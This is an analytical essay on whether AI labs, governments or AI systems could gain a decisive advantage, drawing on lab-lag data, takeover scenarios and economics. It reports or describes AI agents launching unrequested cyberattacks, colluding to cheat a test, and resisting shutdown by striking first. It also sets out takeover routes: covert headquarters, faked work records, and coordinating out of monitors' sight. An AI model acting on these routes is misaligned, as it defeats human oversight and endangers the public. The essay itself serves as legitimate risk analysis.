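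The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These differences matter because the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. OpenAI expected in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

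Having good ideas may be one such bottleneck. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. According to The Rundown AI, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

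The best evidence of how fast AI itself is improving, which none of these figures measures, comes from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

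A doubled pace corresponds to the middle row of the table, where three months are worth a factor of 2. That is far less than 32, and AI that can do tasks twice as long as a rival's would not be enough to conquer the world. The acceleration is more worrying than the current pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

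The writer Ramez Naam is much less impressed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. He finds that the extrapolations are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. This is a serious problem for forecasts built on benchmarks, and it partly applies to METR's result, which also rests largely on tasks with clear answers. But the agents can be much worse at real research than the forecasts imply and still be speeding it up, and Naam's comparison provides little evidence about whether the speed-up will continue.

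Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was right that AI research could speed up well before the rest of the economy. But several companies have sped up at about the same time, which fits Hanson's view better, so the acceleration doesn't show that any company is pulling away.

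### How far behind the followers are

The clearest evidence on lags comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. It was 93 days behind, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score in early September. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights were released in early November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the date of measurement matters.

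Raschka's older figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Followers have stayed two to six months behind through two and a half years of rapid progress. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the lag staying stable in this way while progress speeds up. The stable lag also means that no leader has so far used its position to widen it.

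Other estimates of the gap differ somewhat. In April, the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A follower can thus be further behind in a militarily useful skill than in general ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against tracking the gap over the years with a single set of tests, because every test suits the models of its own period. All these figures exclude models that companies keep for internal use, so the true gaps may be larger.

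### How followers catch up

Rivals can close a gap most easily by using published research. Researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Even a company that publishes nothing shows its rivals what is possible when it releases a product. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, adds that competitors can learn much about a leader's methods from scattered leaks, and that those with the same scientific background may make the same breakthrough soon afterwards without any leak.

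Followers can also copy a model by asking it a large number of questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. This technique, called distillation, is far cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers independently, but it works only while the follower has access to the better model. It usually gives the follower the leader's results without the methods behind them, so a follower that relies on it entirely will find it hard to take the lead.

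A rival can close a gap immediately by stealing the leader's model weights. The weights are files, and a thief who copies them and has enough chips to run the model has the leader's AI as it was that day. The leader continues from the same point, but it also has its staff, data and unfinished experiments. When progress is very fast, the stolen copy goes out of date in weeks unless the thief can also use it to automate research. If the thief can do that, the two sides are nearly level, and the one with more chips has the advantage from then on.

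Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and within a few years it was competing with OpenAI for first place. Recursive self-improvement might reduce this spread of knowledge, since an AI that does the research will not resign and join a competitor. Wu reports a similar argument from Bostrom, that an AI project could avoid the disloyalty that makes human organisations leak. But a company that relies on AIs to do its research keeps more of its knowledge in files, and fewer people are needed to steal it.

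Companies take these leaks seriously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently Anthropic believes that a few pages about how its research works could help a competitor catch up.

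A leader may also give up part of its lead on purpose. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. A pause of that length would cut a three-month lead to two and a half months. At the original pace in the worked example the leader would hardly notice, but at ten times the pace its advantage would fall from a factor of 32 to a factor of 18. (Rival states might try to bring about a longer delay by sabotage.)

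The lead has to survive all of this until the leader has turned better AI into something else. Wu gives the example of nuclear fission, which chemists in Germany discovered in 1938 and which produced no bomb until 1945. Followers would have had plenty of time to catch up in those seven years, and Wu argues that they need less time than the leader, because it is usually quicker to build a defence than the means to dominate. But the delay between discovery and weapon might be shorter if AI also speeds up the building of weapons.

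### Whose lead it is

The lead of closed models over open ones is easily mistaken for the lead of the United States over China. Mozilla measured the first, but a Tom's Hardware headline about its report, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, presented it as the second. The two comparisons overlap because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they can give different results. In Raschka's data, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leader, about three months further back than Kimi. China therefore leads among open-weight models, while the United States leads among all public models, by about 93 days if no closed Chinese model is better than Kimi. Since anyone with enough chips can run Kimi, the United States' lead over any other country with those chips is also at most about 93 days.

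The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could matter enormously to the two companies and to any government worried about one of them becoming too strong, but the American lead over China depends only on the better of the two. A government could also pool its companies' chips and researchers to gain an advantage that none of them has alone, but only if it could make the companies work together.

For an AI system acting on its own, the runner-up is the best AI that people could still use against it, which might be a competitor's model or an older model from its own developer. An AI that escaped its developer's control would therefore have a smaller lead than the developer had over its competitors, because the developer could still use its other models against it.

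Amodei's proposal to slow AI progress says that leading developers could coordinate on a slower pace without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. If every American company slows down by the same amount, their order can stay the same. The lead over China would still shrink unless Chinese developers also slowed down or the United States found another way to hold them back. The third step of the plan is to attempt an agreement with authoritarian governments, and Amodei concedes that some steps may be much harder to achieve than others.

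## The AI system as the holder

An AI system that stopped obeying its developer would start without staff, money or legal standing, and its opponents would include the people who own the computers it runs on. Anyone who expects an AI system to gain a decisive advantage has to explain how its intelligence, or the number of its copies, would make up for these disadvantages.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest case that the AI system itself would hold the advantage. If training leaves a superhuman AI with strange drives, as they expect, it would keep people free and healthy only if that were the most efficient way to achieve its goals, and for nearly all goals it isn't. They argue that property law wouldn't protect people either. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a city whose founders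 give most of the property to ordinary mice, which make the city's big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The humans would soon take over the city, though nobody could predict exactly when.

The mice lose because they can't enforce their rights and nobody else wants to. Many human owners can't enforce their rights either, but they keep their property because courts and police take their side. A baby can inherit a house, and a frail widow can own shares in a company full of people who are stronger and know more about business than she does. Whether people would keep their property too depends on whether any powerful AI systems would side with them, and the mouse city example assumes that none would.

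Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the automation company Mechanize, complain more broadly that the book relies on vague theory and parables instead of evidence. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. It's hard to see what direct evidence there could be about a kind of AI that nobody has built, but the complaint is a good reason to look for a version of the argument that assumes less.

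### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems would win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they might do so. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, but no more.

Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky adapts the figures from a report by Cotra:

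10³⁰ operations to train the AI ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy = 10¹⁶ seconds

The developer could run about 300 million copies of the AI system for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

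The calculation is useful, but the 300 million workers, like the capabilities in Torges's argument, would serve a developer equally well if they followed orders. Karnofsky reaches an AI takeover by assuming at the outset that people, for some unexplained reason, keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He says so openly and plans to discuss motives elsewhere. The essay succeeds in arguing that such a group would be extremely dangerous, but it assumes the command premise without arguing for it.

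### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tries to fill this gap with a story. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next.

In the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. Its researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials votes six to four to continue because a Chinese competitor is close behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

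The United States and China fill their armed forces with AI and robots because they fear each other. In 2029 they reach a peace agreement with the help of their AI systems. The agreement is actually a bargain between the American and Chinese superintelligences, which arrange for a joint successor that inherits the goals of both. The robot economy grows until, in 2030, it starts to reach land that people are using. The joint AI then releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

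The AI uses hardly any force until the end, because governments and companies build almost everything it needs. Each government is trying to gain a military advantage over the other, so one of the stories about nations supplies the means for the story about AI. The scenario also needs a good deal to go wrong in a particular order. If two members of the committee had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have slowed down, and in the alternative ending it does slow down, shuts Agent-4 off and builds safer models. (Kokotajlo calls even that ending a terrifying path that nobody should aim for.)

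### Which AI would have the advantage

Three different AIs pursue the takeover in this story, one after another. "The AI" can refer to at least four things, and each would need something different to stay unified.

| "The AI" | What unity would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Very little, since it is one process with one set of instructions | People can easily stop it, and it may last only as long as its task |
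| All copies of one model | Every copy works towards the same end while doing different jobs | The copies share their training but have different instructions |
| A succession of models | Each model passes its goals on to the next | The older model has to know how to give the newer one particular goals |
| AI systems in general | Systems from rival developers act together against people | Their goals differ, and one could gain by betraying the others |

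The line between one AI and many is blurry. The blogger xuenay (2016) asked how anyone could distinguish many AIs that constantly share information from one AI with many parts. Such a group might coordinate far better than any human organisation even if none of its members were superintelligent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define a single AI as any amount of powerful cognitive machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as it grows. They think the question of one AI or many is probably more semantic than substantive.

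Whether one AI or many took over may matter little to any survivors, but it matters a lot beforehand. If a million agents working for a million customers count as one AI once they stop competing, then a prediction that "a single AI" will win includes a prediction that they will stop. That prediction needs its own evidence. Evidence that one copy deceived its user is relevant, but it falls well short of showing that all the copies would deceive their users for the same purpose.

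### Stable goals and joint action

The command premise is harder for an AI system to meet than it looks. An AI that acts on its own goals doesn't need anyone's obedience, but it has to keep those goals for as long as a takeover lasts. In AI 2027 that is about three years, and an AI couldn't carry out a plan that long if its goal appeared in one conversation and was absent from the next. Developers also keep replacing their models, and every round of training could change the goals.

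A misaligned AI that wanted its successor to share its goals would face the same alignment problem that its developer had failed to solve. Agent-4 does solve it, and in the alternative ending researchers discover that it has learned to interpret the inner workings of neural networks and is using this to shape the next model's goals. An AI that does most of a company's research might well manage that, but it would have to hide one of the field's most important discoveries from the people most eager to make it.

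The copies also have to work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart cooperated to cheat on a test, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the process. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks the episode counts against the idea that language models are superhumanly good at cooperation, because the agents looked for reasons why helping would benefit their own tasks.

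Goedecke is probably right that copies of today's AI models don't act as one mind, but neither do human conspirators, and some of them have overthrown governments. Copies with different tasks might still share an interest in avoiding shutdown or retraining, which could be enough for an alliance. However, nobody has seen AI systems keep up an alliance for years, through changes of model, to pursue a goal larger than their immediate tasks.

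### From data centres to factories

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that an AI system is itself property under current law. To turn its abilities into power, an AI system would have to work in secret, act through people, or wait for people to hand power over.

In Karnofsky's account of the secret route, the AI first needs a "headquarters", meaning property where it can run servers without anyone shutting them down. It could recruit people with money, lies or threats, or with a sincere promise to treat them well once it's in charge. Those people would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the headquarters would look like an ordinary business. Alternatively, the AI could stay on its developer's servers and fake the records to look as if it were doing the company's work. From either base, it could make money, design weapons and break into other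 people's systems. Eventually it might be able to defy governments openly, as many small countries can, because attacking it would do them more harm than it was worth.

Karnofsky assumed that capable intruders can find plenty of security holes, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the UK's hardest test network makes that more plausible. Keeping AI scarce might not help much, because even if people ran only a few human-level AIs, the world would still be full of computers that could run more, and an AI that escaped would have little competition for them.

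Breaking into computers and making money online are the parts of the plan best suited to an AI. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, discusses what else several hundred million clever desk workers would need. A design for a medicine or a machine is of little use until somebody has developed it into a product and made it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo also describes physical infrastructure as the main bottleneck once there is human-level AI in data centres, although he expects the economy to transform very quickly and remove it.

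An AI also depends on infrastructure to keep running. Wu calculates that the computers behind AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, drew more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human player. The comparison is a decade old, but data centres still need power stations, spare parts and people to maintain the cooling. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, so it wouldn't gain a decisive advantage. An AI with long-term goals therefore has a strong reason to wait until robots can do the maintenance.

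For an AI system seeking to take over, waiting is a better plan than secretly building an industrial base, because companies have commercial reasons to build the robots anyway. In Karnofsky's default scenario, too, people do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and putting them in charge of machines. But an AI system that waits has to keep its developer's trust for years, while the developer keeps testing it and other developers catch up. It also has to be the AI that runs the robots. If several companies supply that AI, the takeover depends on how their systems act toward one another.

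### Whether rival AI systems would protect people

Wu describes a stalemate in which many AI systems with different goals each have some power and none can destroy or control the rest. The leading system might not know about some of its rivals. Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that an outcome with several powers is more likely than one with a single winner, because the gaps between developers are narrow, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, and weaker AIs could form coalitions against any AI that became too strong, as states have often done.

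AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now takes close competition seriously. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two competitors only one month behind. At the tenfold pace in the earlier worked example, a one-month lead makes the leader's AI only about 3.2 times as capable as its rivals', instead of 32 times. Two rivals that close behind would be much harder to defeat if they worked together.

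A balance among AI systems might still be terrible for people. Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that if misaligned AI systems ran both the American and the Chinese armed forces, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. She adds that developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, so all of them could have the same incentives to undermine human control. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers a similar worry, that AIs might respect checks and balances among themselves while acting as an unchecked government towards humans. European powers did something similar at the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885. Though deeply suspicious of one another, they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part.

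Wu believes that people would be safer with many AIs than with one, partly because an AI might protect them if their extinction would help its rivals more than itself. This could happen, but the protection would last only as long as it was useful to the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a thousand AIs that all want slightly different strange things would be no better for people than one. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that if developers could make one AI in ten care about people in the right way, those AIs might bargain for a tenth of the universe on humanity's behalf. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near able to do that.

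However, an AI could spoil a conspiracy just by reporting it, even if it didn't care deeply about humanity. Karnofsky's more hopeful Cold Takes essay, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, includes the idea of using some AI systems to criticise and supervise others. If people rewarded an AI for exposing a plot, each member of the plot would have to worry that another would expose it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs might solve this problem by inspecting one another's minds, or by jointly building a third AI that both sides trust, as the two superintelligences do in AI 2027. Humans couldn't take part because they couldn't tell an honest design from a deceptive one. Such cooperation would be hard to start, because an AI that let a competitor examine its mind would give the competitor everything needed to exploit or report it. The AIs would also have to exchange this information without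 their developers noticing. An alliance among copies of one model seems considerably easier than one between models from rival companies, at least until the AIs are so capable that human monitoring hardly matters.

People could also use AI for more ordinary defence, such as fixing software flaws, detecting fraud and perhaps stopping hostile drones. Cotra compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. Karnofsky answers that this fails if the defenders' own AI systems have joined the other side. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. An obedient AI of equal ability might patch software as fast as a hostile one could attack it, but it couldn't vaccinate billions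 of people as fast as a disease could spread.

### Whether an AI would do better by bargaining

Even an AI that had a fair chance of taking over might prefer to trade. Salib and Goldstein first argue that present law instead gives AIs and people a reason to attack each other. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and the owner could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can predict this, so it has a reason to attack first, and people can predict that too. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. Threats of punishment won't deter an AI that already expects to be shut down.

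They propose giving such AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, which corporations already have. Nobody could enforce a single contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, since after a breach there would be no one left to sue. But people and AIs could make billions of small bargains, such as computing power for a cancer cure. Over time the gains from trade would be worth more to both sides than a war.

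The cost of war also leaves room for a deal. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning:

expected share from war = chance of winning × share of resources that survives = 0.5 × 80% = 40%

Both sides would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. If the AI instead has a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 2%, it can expect about 93% from fighting, so people can't hope to keep more than about 7% in a peaceful deal. As the AI gets stronger, the range of deals that both sides would accept shrinks, and people's share falls.

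Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument does not hold for the most powerful AIs. An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and had no use for human labour, would gain nothing by keeping the peace. They write that granting such an AI rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." That AI would have a decisive advantage in nearly the full sense. Their argument is about the AIs that come before it, and whether those would rather trade than risk attempting a takeover.

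An AI could trade peacefully until it was strong enough to stop. To guard against this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights, such as bans on improving their own capabilities without human oversight and on buying weapons or political influence. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, because many coordinating copies might no longer need peace. These rules are sensible, but people would have to detect violations, and AIs might be better at hiding them than people are at finding them.

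An AI that is better than people at everything can still gain from trading with them, which economists explain by comparative advantage. It could benefit from paying people to maintain its servers, for example, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that comparative advantage would lead AIs to respect human property. A farmer takes a hen's eggs and decides what to feed it in return, and other farmers don't consider him a thief. Similarly, an AI that took things from humans wouldn't necessarily get a reputation as a thief among other AIs.

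Bargaining looks like a reason to expect fewer reckless early takeover attempts, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that an AI that could safely take over would choose not to.

### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose nearly all their power without any AI plotting against them. Governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. When AI can do the same work for less, organisations that replace people will outcompete those that don't. A government has less reason to listen to voters when most of its revenue comes from AI companies, and less reason to fear them when its police are automated. The companies that profit can then lobby for laws that speed up the replacement.

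Amadori and colleagues include both this gradual loss of control and a sudden takeover by a single AI in what they call the extinction doctrine. The two may have the same outcome, but the argument from superior intelligence to decisive power covers only the sudden kind. In the gradual case, no AI needs a lead, since ten equally good systems from ten companies could produce the same outcome. No AI has to overcome anyone's resistance, because people give up their positions one at a time, usually for good commercial reasons. Every system might even follow its instructions perfectly. Of the argument's premises, only retention has a close counterpart in the gradual case. A company or country that went back to human labour would fall behind, so nobody could easily reverse the change.

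A large number of AI systems working for competing organisations may not count as a holder of decisive advantage. Weber defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, and these systems may not favour any outcome in common. They could do nearly all the world's work and make most of its decisions without anyone holding a decisive advantage. Proving that no AI system could ever gain one would therefore not prove that people will stay in charge.

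The two dangers can also call for opposite policies. Competition among many developers makes it harder for one AI to dominate, but it also pushes organisations to replace people with AI. Millidge favours a world of many AIs but acknowledges that it could lead to a rapidly growing population of AI copies and evolutionary competition that erodes human values.

Salib and Goldstein's economics suggests a more cheerful outcome. If comparative advantage holds, AIs would keep hiring people, and might pay them very well. Spending could even shift towards work that still needs humans, just as farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of the economy in the twentieth century because they had become so productive. But comparative advantage guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that it pays people enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein recognise that if AIs were short of the energy people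 need to survive, keeping people alive could cost more than their work was worth. A powerful AI might solve the shortage by building fusion reactors, though not necessarily in time.

People could have very high incomes from wages or dividends in an AI economy and still have no means of changing how it was run, because nobody would need their labour enough for a strike to matter. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how much of the economy depends on AI instead of people. Such figures could help detect a loss of human influence even if the AI systems passed every test of obedience.

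## The developer as the holder

A company could win the AI race in two senses. It could sell nearly all AI, much as Google has long handled nearly all web searches, or it could become so strong that no government could make it obey. Google's dominance made it one of the richest companies in history, but it still had to defend itself in court when the American government sued it over its search monopoly. A forecast that one company will take the market is therefore not enough to show that the company could overpower states.

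### What could hand the market to one company

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examine how far the forces that concentrated online platform markets in the early 2000s also apply to AI. In many of those markets, one company came first, others rushed in and lost money for years, and eventually all but one or a few gave up. The survivors then earned monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute this pattern to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data from users and people's reluctance to switch.

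AI development has large economies of scale. The company with the most customers can spread the high cost of training across the most people, and because the same model can correct prose, plan holidays and find errors in code, one round of training serves many industries. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for the leading systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. As the cost of competing rises, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. But the market has been growing too, and they thought it unclear whether the market or the cost would grow faster.

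Network effects are much weaker for AI chatbots than for social networks. A social network is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it, but ChatGPT users gain almost nothing directly when a friend joins.

Developers might gain indirectly from having more users, who produce more data for training the next model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop mathematically. The outcome depends on how strongly new data improves the AI compared with how quickly old data loses its value. Above a certain ratio, the industry tends towards a natural monopoly even if nobody breaks competition law. The paper concludes that AI is crossing this threshold as developers rely more on human feedback and on synthetic data, which AI generates. The part about synthetic data is doubtful, because generating it requires chips rather than users, so a rich newcomer could make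 its own. Korinek and Vipra also think that user data isn't the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging company can benefit more from extra data than the leader does, if the value of extra data falls off quickly enough.

Recursive self-improvement is a more serious reason to expect a winner-take-all market, in which one firm ends up with nearly all sales, because a lead that kept growing could leave no other firm's product worth buying. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But if every leading company has the same plan, a company may need self-improving AI just to stay in the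 market rather than to take it over.

### What keeps several companies in business

OpenAI has already had a commanding position and lost it. In a first draft from September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which built its products on OpenAI's models, took 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

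The leading models had also become very similar. In a blind comparison of answers from the top two, people would have preferred the leader's about 55% of the time. Customers have little reason to pay extra for an advantage that small, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

Three companies were still competing for the lead in 2026, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A new model earns good money for only a few months before a better closed model and a comparable open-weight one appear. Customers now get far better models for about the same price. CNAS considers a monopoly possible, especially if one company achieves recursive self-improvement. But it thinks the most likely outcome is a handful of companies, with high costs keeping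 newcomers out and no company securely in the lead.

Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, even if they make little money themselves. CNAS cites an estimate that they have about 30% of the market and cost about 90% less than equivalent closed models. If the 30% refers to use, their share of the money is tiny:

(30 × 0.1) ÷ (30 × 0.1 + 70 × 1) = 4%

On these figures, closed models would take 96% of the revenue, but their developers couldn't raise prices far before some customers moved to the cheap alternative. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's general warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power.

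Customers seem willing to switch developers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz considers this a poor result. He thinks the company lost ground to OpenAI and others because its models had problems for a while. Established businesses may find it harder to switch, especially once their daily work depends on one company's products. CNAS expects start-ups and consumers to switch more easily.

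Governments could remove the competition that leading developers face from open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a dispute over whether these models need closer scrutiny. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw a model or repair its safeguards once anyone can download it. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics reply that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Both could be right, since a rule that prevents harm might also remove the largest companies' cheapest competitors.

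### Suppliers' share of the money

A company could win the market for models and still pass much of the money on to chip suppliers. CNAS reports that Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, had revenue of $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and kept 56% of it as net profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 11%. Nvidia's position is not entirely safe either, because other designers had about a third of the AI chip market by the end of 2025. But most of those chips come from the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and a production shortage keeps prices high whoever designs them.

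*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed up for $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company has to keep growing quickly to pay these bills.

Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, but it also makes its own chips, runs its own data centres and puts its Gemini models into products that people already use. A supplier in this position can run its models at cost while charging rivals more. If one company ended up with nearly all the sales, it might be one that has never depended on AI for its income.

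### What $3 trillion a year would buy

Amodei has imagined AI companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year. Suppose that one company earned the whole sum. 80,000 Hours puts world output at $110 trillion, so the company's share would be

$3 trillion ÷ $110 trillion = 2.7%

The claim that no company earns as much as 1% today rests on Walmart, whose $680 billion in revenue is the largest of any company and comes to about 0.6%. The imagined company would be more than four times Walmart's size. It would also be about 45 times the size of Anthropic, which is earning $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. (If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% every quarter, it would reach $3 trillion in about two and a half years, though growth that fast rarely lasts.)

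The percentage overstates the company's size. World output counts only the value that each producer adds, while revenue also includes what a company pays its suppliers. If the AI company spent half its revenue on chips, electricity and other supplies, it would add about 1.4% of world output.

Even if the company's revenue equaled 2.7% of world output, everyone else would have the remaining 97.3% and all of the world's armies. A country with a quarter of world output would have an economy nine times the company's revenue. The company would also rely on courts to make its customers pay and on police to guard its buildings.

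A monopoly on powerful AI could do harm without giving a company a decisive advantage. CNAS warns that such a company would be too big to fail, because so much of society would depend on it, and that it could push back against rules it disliked. It could probably win many political fights at home. But a decisive advantage requires overcoming every rival in the world, which is much harder than stopping a government from regulating a company.

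80,000 Hours estimates that employers pay people roughly $50 trillion a year, and suggests that AI projects might eventually earn a similar share of the economy once AI can do nearly all work better than people. A company with a monopoly on that AI would earn about 45% of today's world output. It could then try to outgrow everyone else until it had more than 99% of the world's resources. According to 80,000 Hours, it would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept the risk that a group inside the company might later outgrow the rest of it in the same way.

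Giving up trade is especially awkward for a company, since that is where its revenue comes from. Customers can't keep paying a company more than they produce. To outgrow their output, it would have to stop relying on sales and produce for itself, with its own mines, power stations and factories, and protect them from governments that might want them. The British East India Company shows that a company can rule a large territory, but it did so with its own army, and the British government took over its territories in 1858.

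### A government that can't do without one company

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how a company could gain power over a state without conquest. A state increasingly needs AI to defend itself against AI, and may need it to filter out highly persuasive propaganda. It can buy this protection from any of several companies while their AI is about equally good, but may have only one possible supplier if one company gets far ahead.

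The leading company could use this openly by threatening to withdraw its service. A government could partly prepare for that, for example by insisting on its own copies of the models. Cotra is more worried that the government's AI might really be loyal to the company or its chief executive, as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. Officials might not know anything was wrong until the company gave an order, and by then the government might be unable to function without the AI.

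80,000 Hours illustrates something close to this with a fictional company, Apex AI. Fearing China, the United States puts all its AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the plan is quietly dropped. The models run on Apex's technology and slightly favour its interests, but no weaker AI can detect this. The executives eventually become powerful enough to seize control openly but no longer need to.

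The story is invented, and it requires officials to trust one company's AI for years without finding a good independent check. But it illustrates why a government project might not settle who is in charge. A government can own the project and chair its meetings while the people who supply the AI decide what it recommends.

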